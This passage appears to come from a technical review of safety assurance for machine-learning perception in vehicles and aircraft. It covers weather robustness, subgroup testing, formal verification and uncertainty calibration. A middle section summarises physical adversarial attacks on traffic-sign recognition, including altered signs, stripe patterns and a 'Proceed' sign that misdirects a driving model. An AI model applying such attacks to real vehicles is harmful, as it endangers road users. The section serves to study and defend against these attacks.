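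Weather is only part of the reason for the drops. The clear images came from a different dataset, so some of the loss may come from the change of camera and roads. Clear images from the ACDC roads would have helped to separate this effect from that of the weather. The detectors were also trained without images of bad weather or darkness, so the results show what happens when the training data leave out part of the ODD. A detector trained on night scenes should do better.

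Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the average share of clear-weather mAP that each keeps in bad conditions. Faster R-CNN, an older design, keeps 80%, and YOLO11m keeps 75%. But YOLO11m started from a higher level, so its average score in those conditions is still higher, at 0.51 against 0.45. Similarly, a system is robust under one method in the ISO/IEC draft if its performance drops by less than a set amount, so a detector that is equally poor in all weathers would pass. A safety requirement therefore needs a minimum score for each condition.

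### Lidar in snow

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested how well five lidar detectors found cars in two snowy datasets, WADS-3D from northern Michigan and CADC from Canada. They sorted the scans by how many points came from falling snow and found, counterintuitively, that the detectors scored better in heavier snow.

The falling snow itself didn't help detection, since filtering it out of the WADS-3D scans raised average precision by 6.72% on average. The upward trend remained after filtering, probably because cars in heavier snow returned more laser points (the correlation was 0.82 in WADS-3D), which makes them easier to detect. Yang and Bos think that snow lying on a car makes it slightly bigger and scatters light back to the sensor that smooth paint would reflect away. The labels might also contribute to the trend. If annotators could not make out some cars in the worst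 snow and left them unmarked, the test would not count the detector's failure to find them.

Yang and Bos's finding is mainly a warning about method. A graph of performance against snowfall can be misleading unless the cars at each level of snowfall are equally far away and equally easy to see. The finding does not show that lidar works better in snowstorms. Yang and Bos tested only the detection of cars, and they leave open whether a layer of snow would help lidar detect a pedestrian. An earlier study that they cite found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, although it pooled recordings from different lidars.

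### Aircraft and trains

Comparable scores for aircraft, trains and ships are much harder to find. The MLEAP project set a demanding target for software that transcribes air traffic control radio, which was an error rate of no more than 10% of words whatever the noise, accent or speed of speech. For its collision avoidance networks, the project tried two ways of offsetting an unbalanced dataset, in which some situations are much rarer than others. According to EASA's full report on the project, neither clearly improved generalisation. This result comes from only one application, but it suggests that giving rare cases more weight in training does not reliably solve the problem.

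Small test sets are a more basic obstacle. The project had only three test images of lightning damage, so it could not have plotted detection against lighting or dirt. On the railways, the consistent results with the synthetic SynRailObs dataset do not replace a test on a real line in snow.

### Weak subgroups behind a good average

YOLO11m's mAP was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, even though its score for people fell from 0.64 to 0.57. The mean gives every class equal weight, so a better score on just 23 buses cancelled out a worse one on 238 people, and anyone who read only the mean would conclude that fog was harmless.

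Developers should therefore report results for each subgroup that matters to safety, such as people at night or half-hidden signs in rain. Results for small subgroups are uncertain, however. The night score for trucks, 0.06, is based on only 22 trucks, of which the detector found five. The true share of trucks it finds at night could be anywhere from 8% to 45%. Even 45% is poor, but if the result had been less extreme, such a small sample couldn't have shown whether the detector met its requirement.

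Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a detector misses 5% of objects in every subgroup and the team tests 100 subgroups of 100 objects each, about three will show a miss rate of 10% or more by chance. The team can retest those three on new images. A weak subgroup that scored well by chance is harder to notice, and the only protection is to collect more data for the subgroups where a miss would do the most harm. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to justify how they divide the results, which makes it harder to choose groups that hide a weakness.

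### Several disturbances at once

The draft also requires testing each disturbance separately where possible, and testing meaningful combinations. EASA expects the performance tests to cover all pairs of ODD parameters, but tests of pairs, like datasets built from pairs, can miss combinations of three. Suppose a detector needs a sign to have at least 10% of its normal contrast. Fog leaves 30%, dirt on the lens halves the contrast, and weak light halves it again. Any two of these conditions leave at least 15%, so the detector would pass every test of a pair, but it would fail when all three occur together and leave 7.5%.

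| Conditions | Contrast left | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30% | Yes |
| Fog and dirt | 15% | Yes |
| Fog and weak light | 15% | Yes |
| Dirt and weak light | 25% | Yes |
| Fog, dirt and weak light | 7.5% | No |

A detector can pass tests with each disturbance alone and with every pair, then fail when fog, low light and a dirty lens combine. The effects of real disturbances don't simply multiply, but the disturbances often share a cause. In winter, for example, road spray, low light and fog tend to occur together.

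### Searching for corner cases

EASA calls a situation an edge case if it is rare on one parameter of the ODD, and a corner case if it is rare on at least two. Corner cases soon become too rare to collect by driving. If 2% of signs are in fog, 5% are in twilight and 3% are half hidden, and these conditions are independent, only about one sign in 33,000 meets all three.

Developers can work out from the ODD which combinations of conditions look dangerous, or identify what the scenes of failures in the field had in common. They can also automate the search in a simulator. For instance, a program generates a scene with a pedestrian and records the detector's confidence. It then varies the fog, the angle of the sun and the person's clothing, keeps the changes that lower the confidence, and repeats until the detector misses the person. This black-box search uses only the detector's outputs, whereas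 a white-box search also uses the network's internal calculations to choose the next change.

Another method, multi-level splitting, also estimates how often such failures occur. Suppose that a detector misses the pedestrian in one random simulated scene in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to find a single failure. With splitting, the program generates 1,000 scenes and keeps the 10% with the lowest confidence. It produces 1,000 new variations of those, in realistic proportions, again keeps the lowest 10%, and continues in this way. If the scenes that remain after six rounds are all failures, the estimated rate is

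0.1⁶ = one in a million,

after only 6,000 runs. This works if confidence falls gradually as scenes approach a failure. If the detector is confident right up to the edge of a small region where it fails, the program has nothing to follow and may never get there.

For this reason, a search that finds no failure does not show that there are none. The ISO/IEC draft states that such statistical methods can provide counter-examples but not guarantees. The space of possible scenes is also too large to cover. Ten scene parameters with ten levels each make ten billion scenes, which would take more than 300 years to test at one per second. Random sampling can easily miss a small failure region. A region that spans a tenth of the range of each of six parameters fills a millionth of the space, and 100,000 random scenes have a 90% chance of missing it. The search also can't find failures caused by anything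 outside the simulator's parameters, such as a person carrying a mattress if nobody has included that case.

The rule of three does not apply to a directed search, because the search deliberately departs from the mix of scenes the vehicle will meet. Mathematical proofs can rule out failures completely, but for large networks they usually cover only small changes to particular inputs.

A safety case can still use a search that found no failures if the developers show that the method is good at finding them. One way is to run it on an earlier version of the detector with known failures, without telling the search team what they are. If the team finds 18 of 20, then finding none in the new version is meaningful evidence, but it would not be if the team had found only four.

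## Worst-case inputs: attacks and mathematical proofs of robustness

Unlike a search, a mathematical proof can rule out failures. Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A model f is locally robust at an input x if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) is acceptable,

which means that the output stays acceptable for every input x′ within a distance ε of x. For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any single colour value. If ε is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, every value in a photograph of a stop sign may rise or fall by up to eight levels, in any pattern, and the model must still report a stop sign.

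### Why ordinary tests miss the worst case

Suppose a simple model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of +w or −w, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is high enough. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about εw√n. Someone who knows the weights can lower every value with a positive weight by ε and raise all the others by ε, which lowers the total by εwn. For the six million values in a high-definition frame, this change is about 2,500 times as large as the typical random one, so a test with random noise would practically never produce a change close to that size. Many real networks, though more complicated, behave roughly like this for small changes to the input.

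An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. Developers look for these inputs with methods such as projected gradient descent. This method calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that error, brings any that are outside the permitted range back within it, and repeats.

Ordinary camera noise will almost never produce a worst-case pattern, so a model's poor performance on one is weak evidence about accidents. It matters more if someone may want to interfere with the vehicle.

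### Altered road signs and real cars

An attacker can't easily change the pixels inside a car's camera but can put a sticker on a road sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports a similar attack on a commercial car in real driving conditions and describes it as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

Later tests on more cars had mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, car and the model used to design the attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks that did work had a 100% success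 rate against certain functions.

Part of the explanation may be that the cars remember signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign's position, so an attack that hides the sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works 90% of the time, independently at each, it hides the sign throughout with a probability of only

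0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

The same memory helps an attacker trying to make the car detect a false sign, because one detection is enough. If the chance of detection is 10% at each of the 20 moments, the attack succeeds 88% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the model's parameters.

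*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested altered signs designed to make commercial cars report a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, and the cars did so in 97% of drives past them. The drives took place on one sunny afternoon. An attack counted as successful if the false sign appeared on the car's display, so the result does not show that the cars would brake for it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets but could still fail to affect the complete driving system.

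*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how repeated patterns, such as black-and-white stripes, can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Attackers can also exploit a model's ability to read text. In research from the University of California, Santa Cruz, a sign with the word "Proceed" could direct a driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that the team used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and that the result does not necessarily mean existing vehicles are in danger.

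### How a proof works

Most networks in verification research use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Everything else in a simple network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so a solver can treat the whole network as a set of constraints. If a neuron's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output y = ReLU(z) satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),

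where a is a switch that is either 0 or 1. With a = 1 the constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. The engineer adds the permitted range of inputs and the opposite of the desired property, such as "some other sign scores higher than the stop sign". The solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, which the engineer can check by running it through the network. If the solver shows that there is no solution, it has proved the property.

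Proofs are difficult because a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of switch settings. Solvers rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the work can still grow very quickly as the network gets larger.

Abstract interpretation avoids the switches by passing ranges through the layers instead of single values. Take a tiny network that calculates

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

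for x between −1 and 1. One of the two terms is always zero, so f(x) never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic calculates a range for each term separately. Both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. If the safety limit is 1.5, the network meets it, but this method can't prove it, because the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

A tool can solve this by splitting the range. For x between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the sum is at most 1, and the same reasoning works for x between 0 and 1. It can also use sloping bounds that keep x in the formula:

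ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the tool adds these, x cancels out and leaves an upper limit of exactly 1. The leading tools use sloping bounds and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. If a tool runs out of time, it has not shown whether the network is safe.

### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system, is the best-known test case. Researchers replaced its lookup tables with 45 neural networks to save memory. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 would take up about 2.3 megabytes. The five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

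Comparing the networks with the tables does not cover encounters that fall between the table entries, but a proof can. Researchers wrote ten properties to prove. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Another is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Tools have proved the first property for all 45 networks and the second for most of them.

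Researchers check four of the properties on every network and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 with a time limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

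Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, but whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice, because the drone's turn changes the inputs for the next decision. Closed-loop reachability analysis covers that sequence. It starts with a range of positions and speeds, calculates every piece of advice the network could give within that range, and works out everywhere the aircraft could then be. It repeats these steps until the aircraft have passed each other. If none of the calculated ranges includes a collision, every encounter that starts in the original range is safe.

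This result also depends on the model of how the aircraft move, for example on whether the other aircraft may turn. The ranges include some positions that the aircraft can't reach, and this excess can build up. If it widens the range by 10% at each step, the range is 45 times as wide after 40 steps, and the tool may report that a collision is possible when it isn't. Belkacem and colleagues describe a variant that divides the range into cells and calculates an upper limit on the probability of reaching a dangerous state.

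### What the tools could do in 2026

The competition runs rival tools on the same tasks. It had eight teams in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report, and eleven teams with 13 tools in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Nearly a third of those tasks come from one benchmark with very small text classifiers, so the results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

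| Networks | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters each | Suitable advice over ranges of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, up to 262,000 | Prediction stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
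| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after pixel changes of 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG16 result shows that a tool can sometimes handle a very large network if the permitted changes are small enough. The traffic sign result shows that an average score reveals little about the worst case. Two of the three classifiers identify more than 95% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved robustness for any of the images tried. The sample was only nine images, and these networks reduce most of their parameters to +1 or −1, so the result may not apply to other designs.

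Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report this trade-off for classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. One trained to withstand changes of up to two levels was right on 84% of test images and provably robust on 66%. The same design trained to withstand larger changes, of up to eight levels, was right on only 57% and provably robust on 35%.

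The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one tool, 58 for another and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had none. These counts may be too low, because the correct answer is usually unknown and a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence about the tool. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to produce proofs that other software could check.

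Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's computer rounds numbers, so a network proved to stay just within a limit can exceed it in operation. Engineers can require a margin larger than the possible rounding error, or use a tool that accounts for rounding on the vehicle's hardware.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

Most of these proofs are local, meaning that each covers only a small region around one input. Belkacem and colleagues note that tools can verify a property over the whole input space only in special cases where the model has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. For a camera, a developer might prove robustness around 10,000 test photographs, but the next photograph the car takes will lie outside those regions. The developer can estimate how often the model is robust on new photographs, but that estimate, like any other test result,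 depends on how the team chose the sample.

Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of the changes that matter on the road. If fog has a brightness of 200 and halves the contrast, a dark pixel with a value of 20 becomes 110, a change of 90 levels. An ε of 90 would cover this, but it would also cover changes that no model could withstand, such as turning a sign whose pixel values all lie between 50 and 230 into a uniform grey. Rotating a sign slightly causes a similar problem, because pixels along its edges can change from nearly black to nearly white while the sign remains easy to read.

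Developers can instead model a real disturbance, such as haze, and vary that. If they add artificial haze to a photograph and change only its thickness, the tool has to cover one number instead of six million. The proof still applies only to that photograph, and how well it reflects real conditions depends on how closely the artificial haze resembles real haze.

Proving robustness to camera movement is harder. One benchmark in the competition covers it by giving each pixel a range that includes all the values it takes during the movement. The winner proved 93 of the 100 tasks, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car at 50 km/h moves about 46,000 times that distance between two frames.

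Another approach puts an image generator in front of the model, so that a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, control the picture. In a benchmark of this kind, the winner proved the required property in 8 of the 21 tasks and refuted it in 12. The proofs apply only to pictures that the generator can make, so their usefulness depends on how realistic those pictures are.

Someone also has to specify the property mathematically before a tool can prove it. This is feasible for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a photograph with a known label, but a proof that the output stays the same is no use if the model already misses the pedestrian in that photograph.

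### Formal, statistical and empirical methods

The MLEAP project compared proofs with two other ways of assessing a model. Statistical methods calculate scores on a dataset, while empirical methods depend partly on human judgement, for example in a field trial. Belkacem and colleagues rate their suitability as follows (shortened):

| Purpose | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training process | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
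| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring corner cases | For very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistical methods |
| Which states the system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large models and input spaces | Needs people | By sampling | Locally |

The ratings are judgements made in advance, not measurements. Numalis, one of the three partners, sells a tool based on abstract interpretation, which is a formal method. Even so, the table gives formal methods a limited role. Belkacem and colleagues say most of the tools are still academic, and recommend combining methods to cover as much of the input space as possible. For the stop-sign detector, a team could use statistical tests to measure the miss rate in real fog, proofs to rule out errors caused by slight sensor noise in selected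 images, and a field trial to find conditions that nobody had listed.

### Contracts that limit perception error

A perception contract specifies how far the perception system's output may be from the truth. Engineers then prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error remains within that limit, which avoids having to define a pedestrian or a car in pixels. Suppose a car must start braking when the vehicle ahead is 50 metres away, and the contract allows a 10% error in the estimated distance. At 50 metres, the estimate could be as high as 55 metres, so the car has to brake when the estimate falls to 55. If it waited for an estimate of 50, the true distance might be only about 45 metres.

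Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, express this as two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave, and M(x) the set of outputs that the contract allows when the true state is x. For every x in R:

- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for all environmental conditions e that the contract covers, where h is the perception system.
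- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every allowed output y in M(x), where g is the controller and f describes how the vehicle moves.

Engineers can prove correctness without analysing the network, because correctness concerns only the controller and the vehicle's motion. Conformance is harder to establish, and in practice researchers check it against data, so it is subject to the usual limits of sampling. The advantage is that the error is in metres, which engineers can relate directly to braking distance.

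Miao and colleagues also use the idea while the car is driving. Their software takes the perception system's output, estimates which true states could have produced it, and has the controller act on the riskiest of them. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios, in varied weather, where the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and the corrected trips took 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the contract they had learned from data did not fully conform.

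Missed objects make this approach harder to use. If heavy rain can hide a car 30 metres ahead from the detector, a car could be there even when the detector reports an empty road. A controller that always assumed the riskiest state would therefore have to brake in heavy rain even when the road was empty.

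## Uncertainty estimates: whether the model's confidence can be relied on

If a controller had a reliable measure of the perception system's current uncertainty, it would not have to brake on every rainy road. Detectors give a confidence for each bounding box, but this is also an output of the trained model and can be as wrong as the box. Before a vehicle acts on a confidence of 90%, developers have to show that about 90% of detections with that confidence are correct, in rain as well as in sunshine.

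### Types of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy or ambiguous input. A shape in the glare that covers only ten pixels could be a child or a post, and more training would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A detector may have a clear view of a person in a wheelchair and still give low confidence because the training set contained very few wheelchairs. More data would help. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a car that measures its speed by the rotation of its wheels. The exact wheel diameter is uncertain when the car starts, but measurements reduce that uncertainty.

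Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add ontological uncertainty, which arises when the engineers' description of the world is incomplete. In the Tempe crash, for example, no confidence value could have warned of a case that Uber's designers had left out. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) argues that reliable numbers are no longer possible at this level and that engineers must rely largely on qualitative judgement. (It treats doubt about the safety argument itself as a separate matter.)

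| Source of uncertainty | What the vehicle can do | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or ambiguous input | Slow down for a closer look; check another sensor | Improve the sensor |
| Lack of knowledge | Slow down, keep a wide distance or stop | Collect and label more examples |
| Incomplete description of the domain | Nothing specific, because no estimate covers it | Restrict the ODD; learn from operation |

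### What a vehicle can do with an estimate

A landing aircraft can discard the camera's result and use another landing aid or go around. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors that discard runway detections when the uncertainty is too high. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), the network estimates the uncertainty of each runway point's position. A consistency check adapted from satellite navigation then rejects faulty outputs.

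The benefit can also be a shorter safety margin. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, simulated two vehicles driving one behind the other at 60 to 80 km/h. The safe distance depends on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, and so on the grip of the road under it. If the follower underestimates that grip, it drives too close. The follower can always assume the best possible grip, or it can use a learned estimate together with its uncertainty. These are the average safe distances for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds:

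| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Always assume the best possible grip | 14.7 m |
| Use the estimate with one fixed uncertainty for all situations | 13.7 m |
| Use the estimate, but assume the best grip when it is too uncertain | 12.6 m |
| Choose a grip value that the true one is very unlikely to exceed | 10.6 m |
| The same, with a looser limit while a driver supervises | 10.4 m |

The last method shortens the distance by 29%. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, which is closer to a human's, the reduction is only 13%, because the reaction time accounts for most of the distance.

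The simulation drew the learned estimate's errors from a known bell curve, so the estimate's uncertainty was correct by construction. The accepted probability of underestimating the grip was one in a million without driver supervision and one in 100,000 with it. By the rule of three, checking the one-in-a-million figure on real roads would take three million independent measurements without an underestimate.

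### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a detector makes 100 detections at 90% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is overconfident by ten percentage points. A well-calibrated detector would do this badly only about once in 500 such tests, so 100 detections are enough to reveal the problem. Ten detections would be too few, because a well-calibrated detector gets eight or fewer right 26% of the time. The result also depends on how much a detection must overlap the true object to count as right, so a detector can be well calibrated at an overlap (IoU) threshold of 0.5 and overconfident at 0.7.

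The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort the detections into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that is right, and calculate

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share that is right and conf(b) is the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

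Averaging over bins can hide a large error in a small one:

| Average confidence | Detections | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,900 | 99% | 0 points |
| 60% | 100 | 20% | 40 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, even though the model's confidence is poorly calibrated on the uncertain detections, where the vehicle most needs a reliable confidence estimate.

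Errors can also cancel out inside a bin. Suppose that a detector makes 1,000 detections with 90% confidence. Of these, 800 are in daylight, where 95% are right, and 200 are at night, where 70% are right. Overall, 90% are right, so the gap is zero even though the detector is overconfident by 20 points at night. Developers therefore need separate calibration figures for day and night, as they do for miss rates.

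A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful either. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every input has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which outputs are wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises this. The model would score 0.16, whereas one that was certain and right every time would score zero.

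A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T, chosen on held-out data, before converting them into probabilities. For two classes, T = 1.58 turns a confidence of 90% into 80%, which would correct the overconfident detector above. Temperature scaling never changes the order of a two-class model's outputs, so a wrong detection that ranked above a right one still does.

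These corrections may also stop working when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested them on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. On corrupted sensor data, the corrected models' calibration was nearly as poor as the uncorrected model's. Corrections that also accounted for how close an input was to familiar data worked better, including for classification when the developers calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore. Outside transport, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that corrupting pictures of faces reduced a classifier's accuracy from 85% to 61% and raised its ECE to 0.27. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the classifier was still about 88% confident on average.

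### Missed objects have no confidence

A detector gives no confidence score for an object it misses. Suppose a detector is shown 100 pedestrians and draws 60 boxes at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right. Its calibration is perfect, but it has missed 46 pedestrians, and the expected calibration error (ECE) does not include them.

The detector may have produced candidate boxes for some of the missed pedestrians at an earlier stage. A detector can produce thousands of candidate boxes per image and then discard those with low scores. A vehicle could keep more of them in poor visibility, but this would cause more false alarms. Keeping more boxes also does not help if none of them covers the pedestrian, so a safety case needs evidence about recall as well as calibration.

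### Ensembles and dropout sampling

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting values. The vehicle runs all of them and compares their answers. Dropout sampling runs a single network several times on each image, randomly switching off some of its internal signals each time. In both methods, disagreement between the answers is meant to indicate epistemic uncertainty.

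The usual calculation measures uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which for two classes runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (fifty-fifty):

- total uncertainty = entropy of the average answer
- aleatoric part = average entropy of the individual answers
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric.

With four networks and the question of whether an object is a person, the results might be:

| Probabilities for "person" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
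|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, all four networks have low confidence, which suggests that the picture is ambiguous. In the second, each network has high confidence, but their predictions conflict. The third row could represent an image of a person lying on a railway track, a case missing from the training images. All four networks may then classify the person as background, and their agreement makes the wrong prediction look reliable.

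An ensemble of four networks needs four times as much computing as a single network, both in training and in the vehicle. Dropout sampling avoids the extra training but still needs several runs per image. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, see this as an obstacle in systems that must respond in real time. An ensemble needs less computing if its members share most of one network and duplicate only the last part, but they then have even more in common.

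### Can the two parts be separated?

The calculation always gives an aleatoric and an epistemic value, but the two may not measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods, mostly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Wherever the calculation could be applied, the two values ranked the images similarly, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order. Some of the overlap is real, because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data. The paper estimates that, for a related calculation, this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

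*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews evidence that aleatoric and epistemic estimates are about equally good at picking out unfamiliar inputs, which is the intended use of epistemic estimates, and at predicting where human annotators disagree, which is the intended use of aleatoric ones. The study of faces found much the same for corrupted images. At detecting the corruption, the epistemic estimate had an AUROC of 0.599 and the aleatoric one 0.587, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

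*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) obtained the opposite result with a different method. On video of pedestrians, its aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a correlation of 0.048. Low correlation is necessary for separation but doesn't prove it, because two independent sets of random numbers would be uncorrelated too. The paper also reports that the aleatoric estimate was higher for badly placed boxes and that the epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the networks got larger. The first result is good evidence, but the second is harder to interpret because a larger network trained on the same images still lacks the same examples.

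*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that developers can separate uncertainty caused by ambiguous inputs from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge, with a guarantee, if they have several independent labels for each input. Disagreement between annotators shows which pictures are ambiguous. However, getting several people to label every object would multiply the cost of a driving dataset.

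Other critics question the uncertainty estimates or the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that the usual methods ignore systematic errors in the model and therefore overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. In a small artificial example with dropout sampling, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the epistemic estimate was too low wherever the data were noisy. A vehicle could then treat an unfamiliar object as a blurred one and wait for a clearer view, which might not help. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the concepts researchers use them to describe.

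*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the distinction as helpful but "not crucial", since both kinds of uncertainty can go into the same estimate of risk. That is reasonable for the decision to brake, but developers need the distinction when choosing between a better camera and more training data. They can test whether the network's estimates separate the two kinds by blurring pictures of familiar objects and, separately, showing it clear pictures of unfamiliar ones. Each estimate should respond to only one of these changes.

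### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software that estimates how often a model is wrong in conditions like the current ones. It treats the model as a black box, so the model needs neither retraining nor extra runs. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper for a model that classifies German traffic signs. They added nine kinds of artificial disturbance to the images, such as rain, haze, motion blur and dirt on the lens. A decision tree then grouped the images by these conditions.

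Each group contained at least 200 images that the model had not trained on. From the errors in a group, the wrapper calculates an upper limit on the error rate with 99.9% confidence. For 200 independent images without an error, this limit is

1 − 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 3.4%.

If the car later meets the same conditions, the wrapper reports the limit for that group. Experts can read the tree and check whether its questions make sense, which they can't do with an ensemble.

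The study also combined successive images of the same sign. The model misclassified 7.9% of single images, while a majority vote over ten images was wrong in 3.7% of cases. Multiplying the error rates as if the ten images were independent would give an error rate of about one in 100 billion, far below the observed one in 27. The study's wrapper instead uses how far the earlier answers agree and how certain they were. For 66% of the cases, it could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% with 99.9% confidence, and its estimates were not overconfident on the test data.

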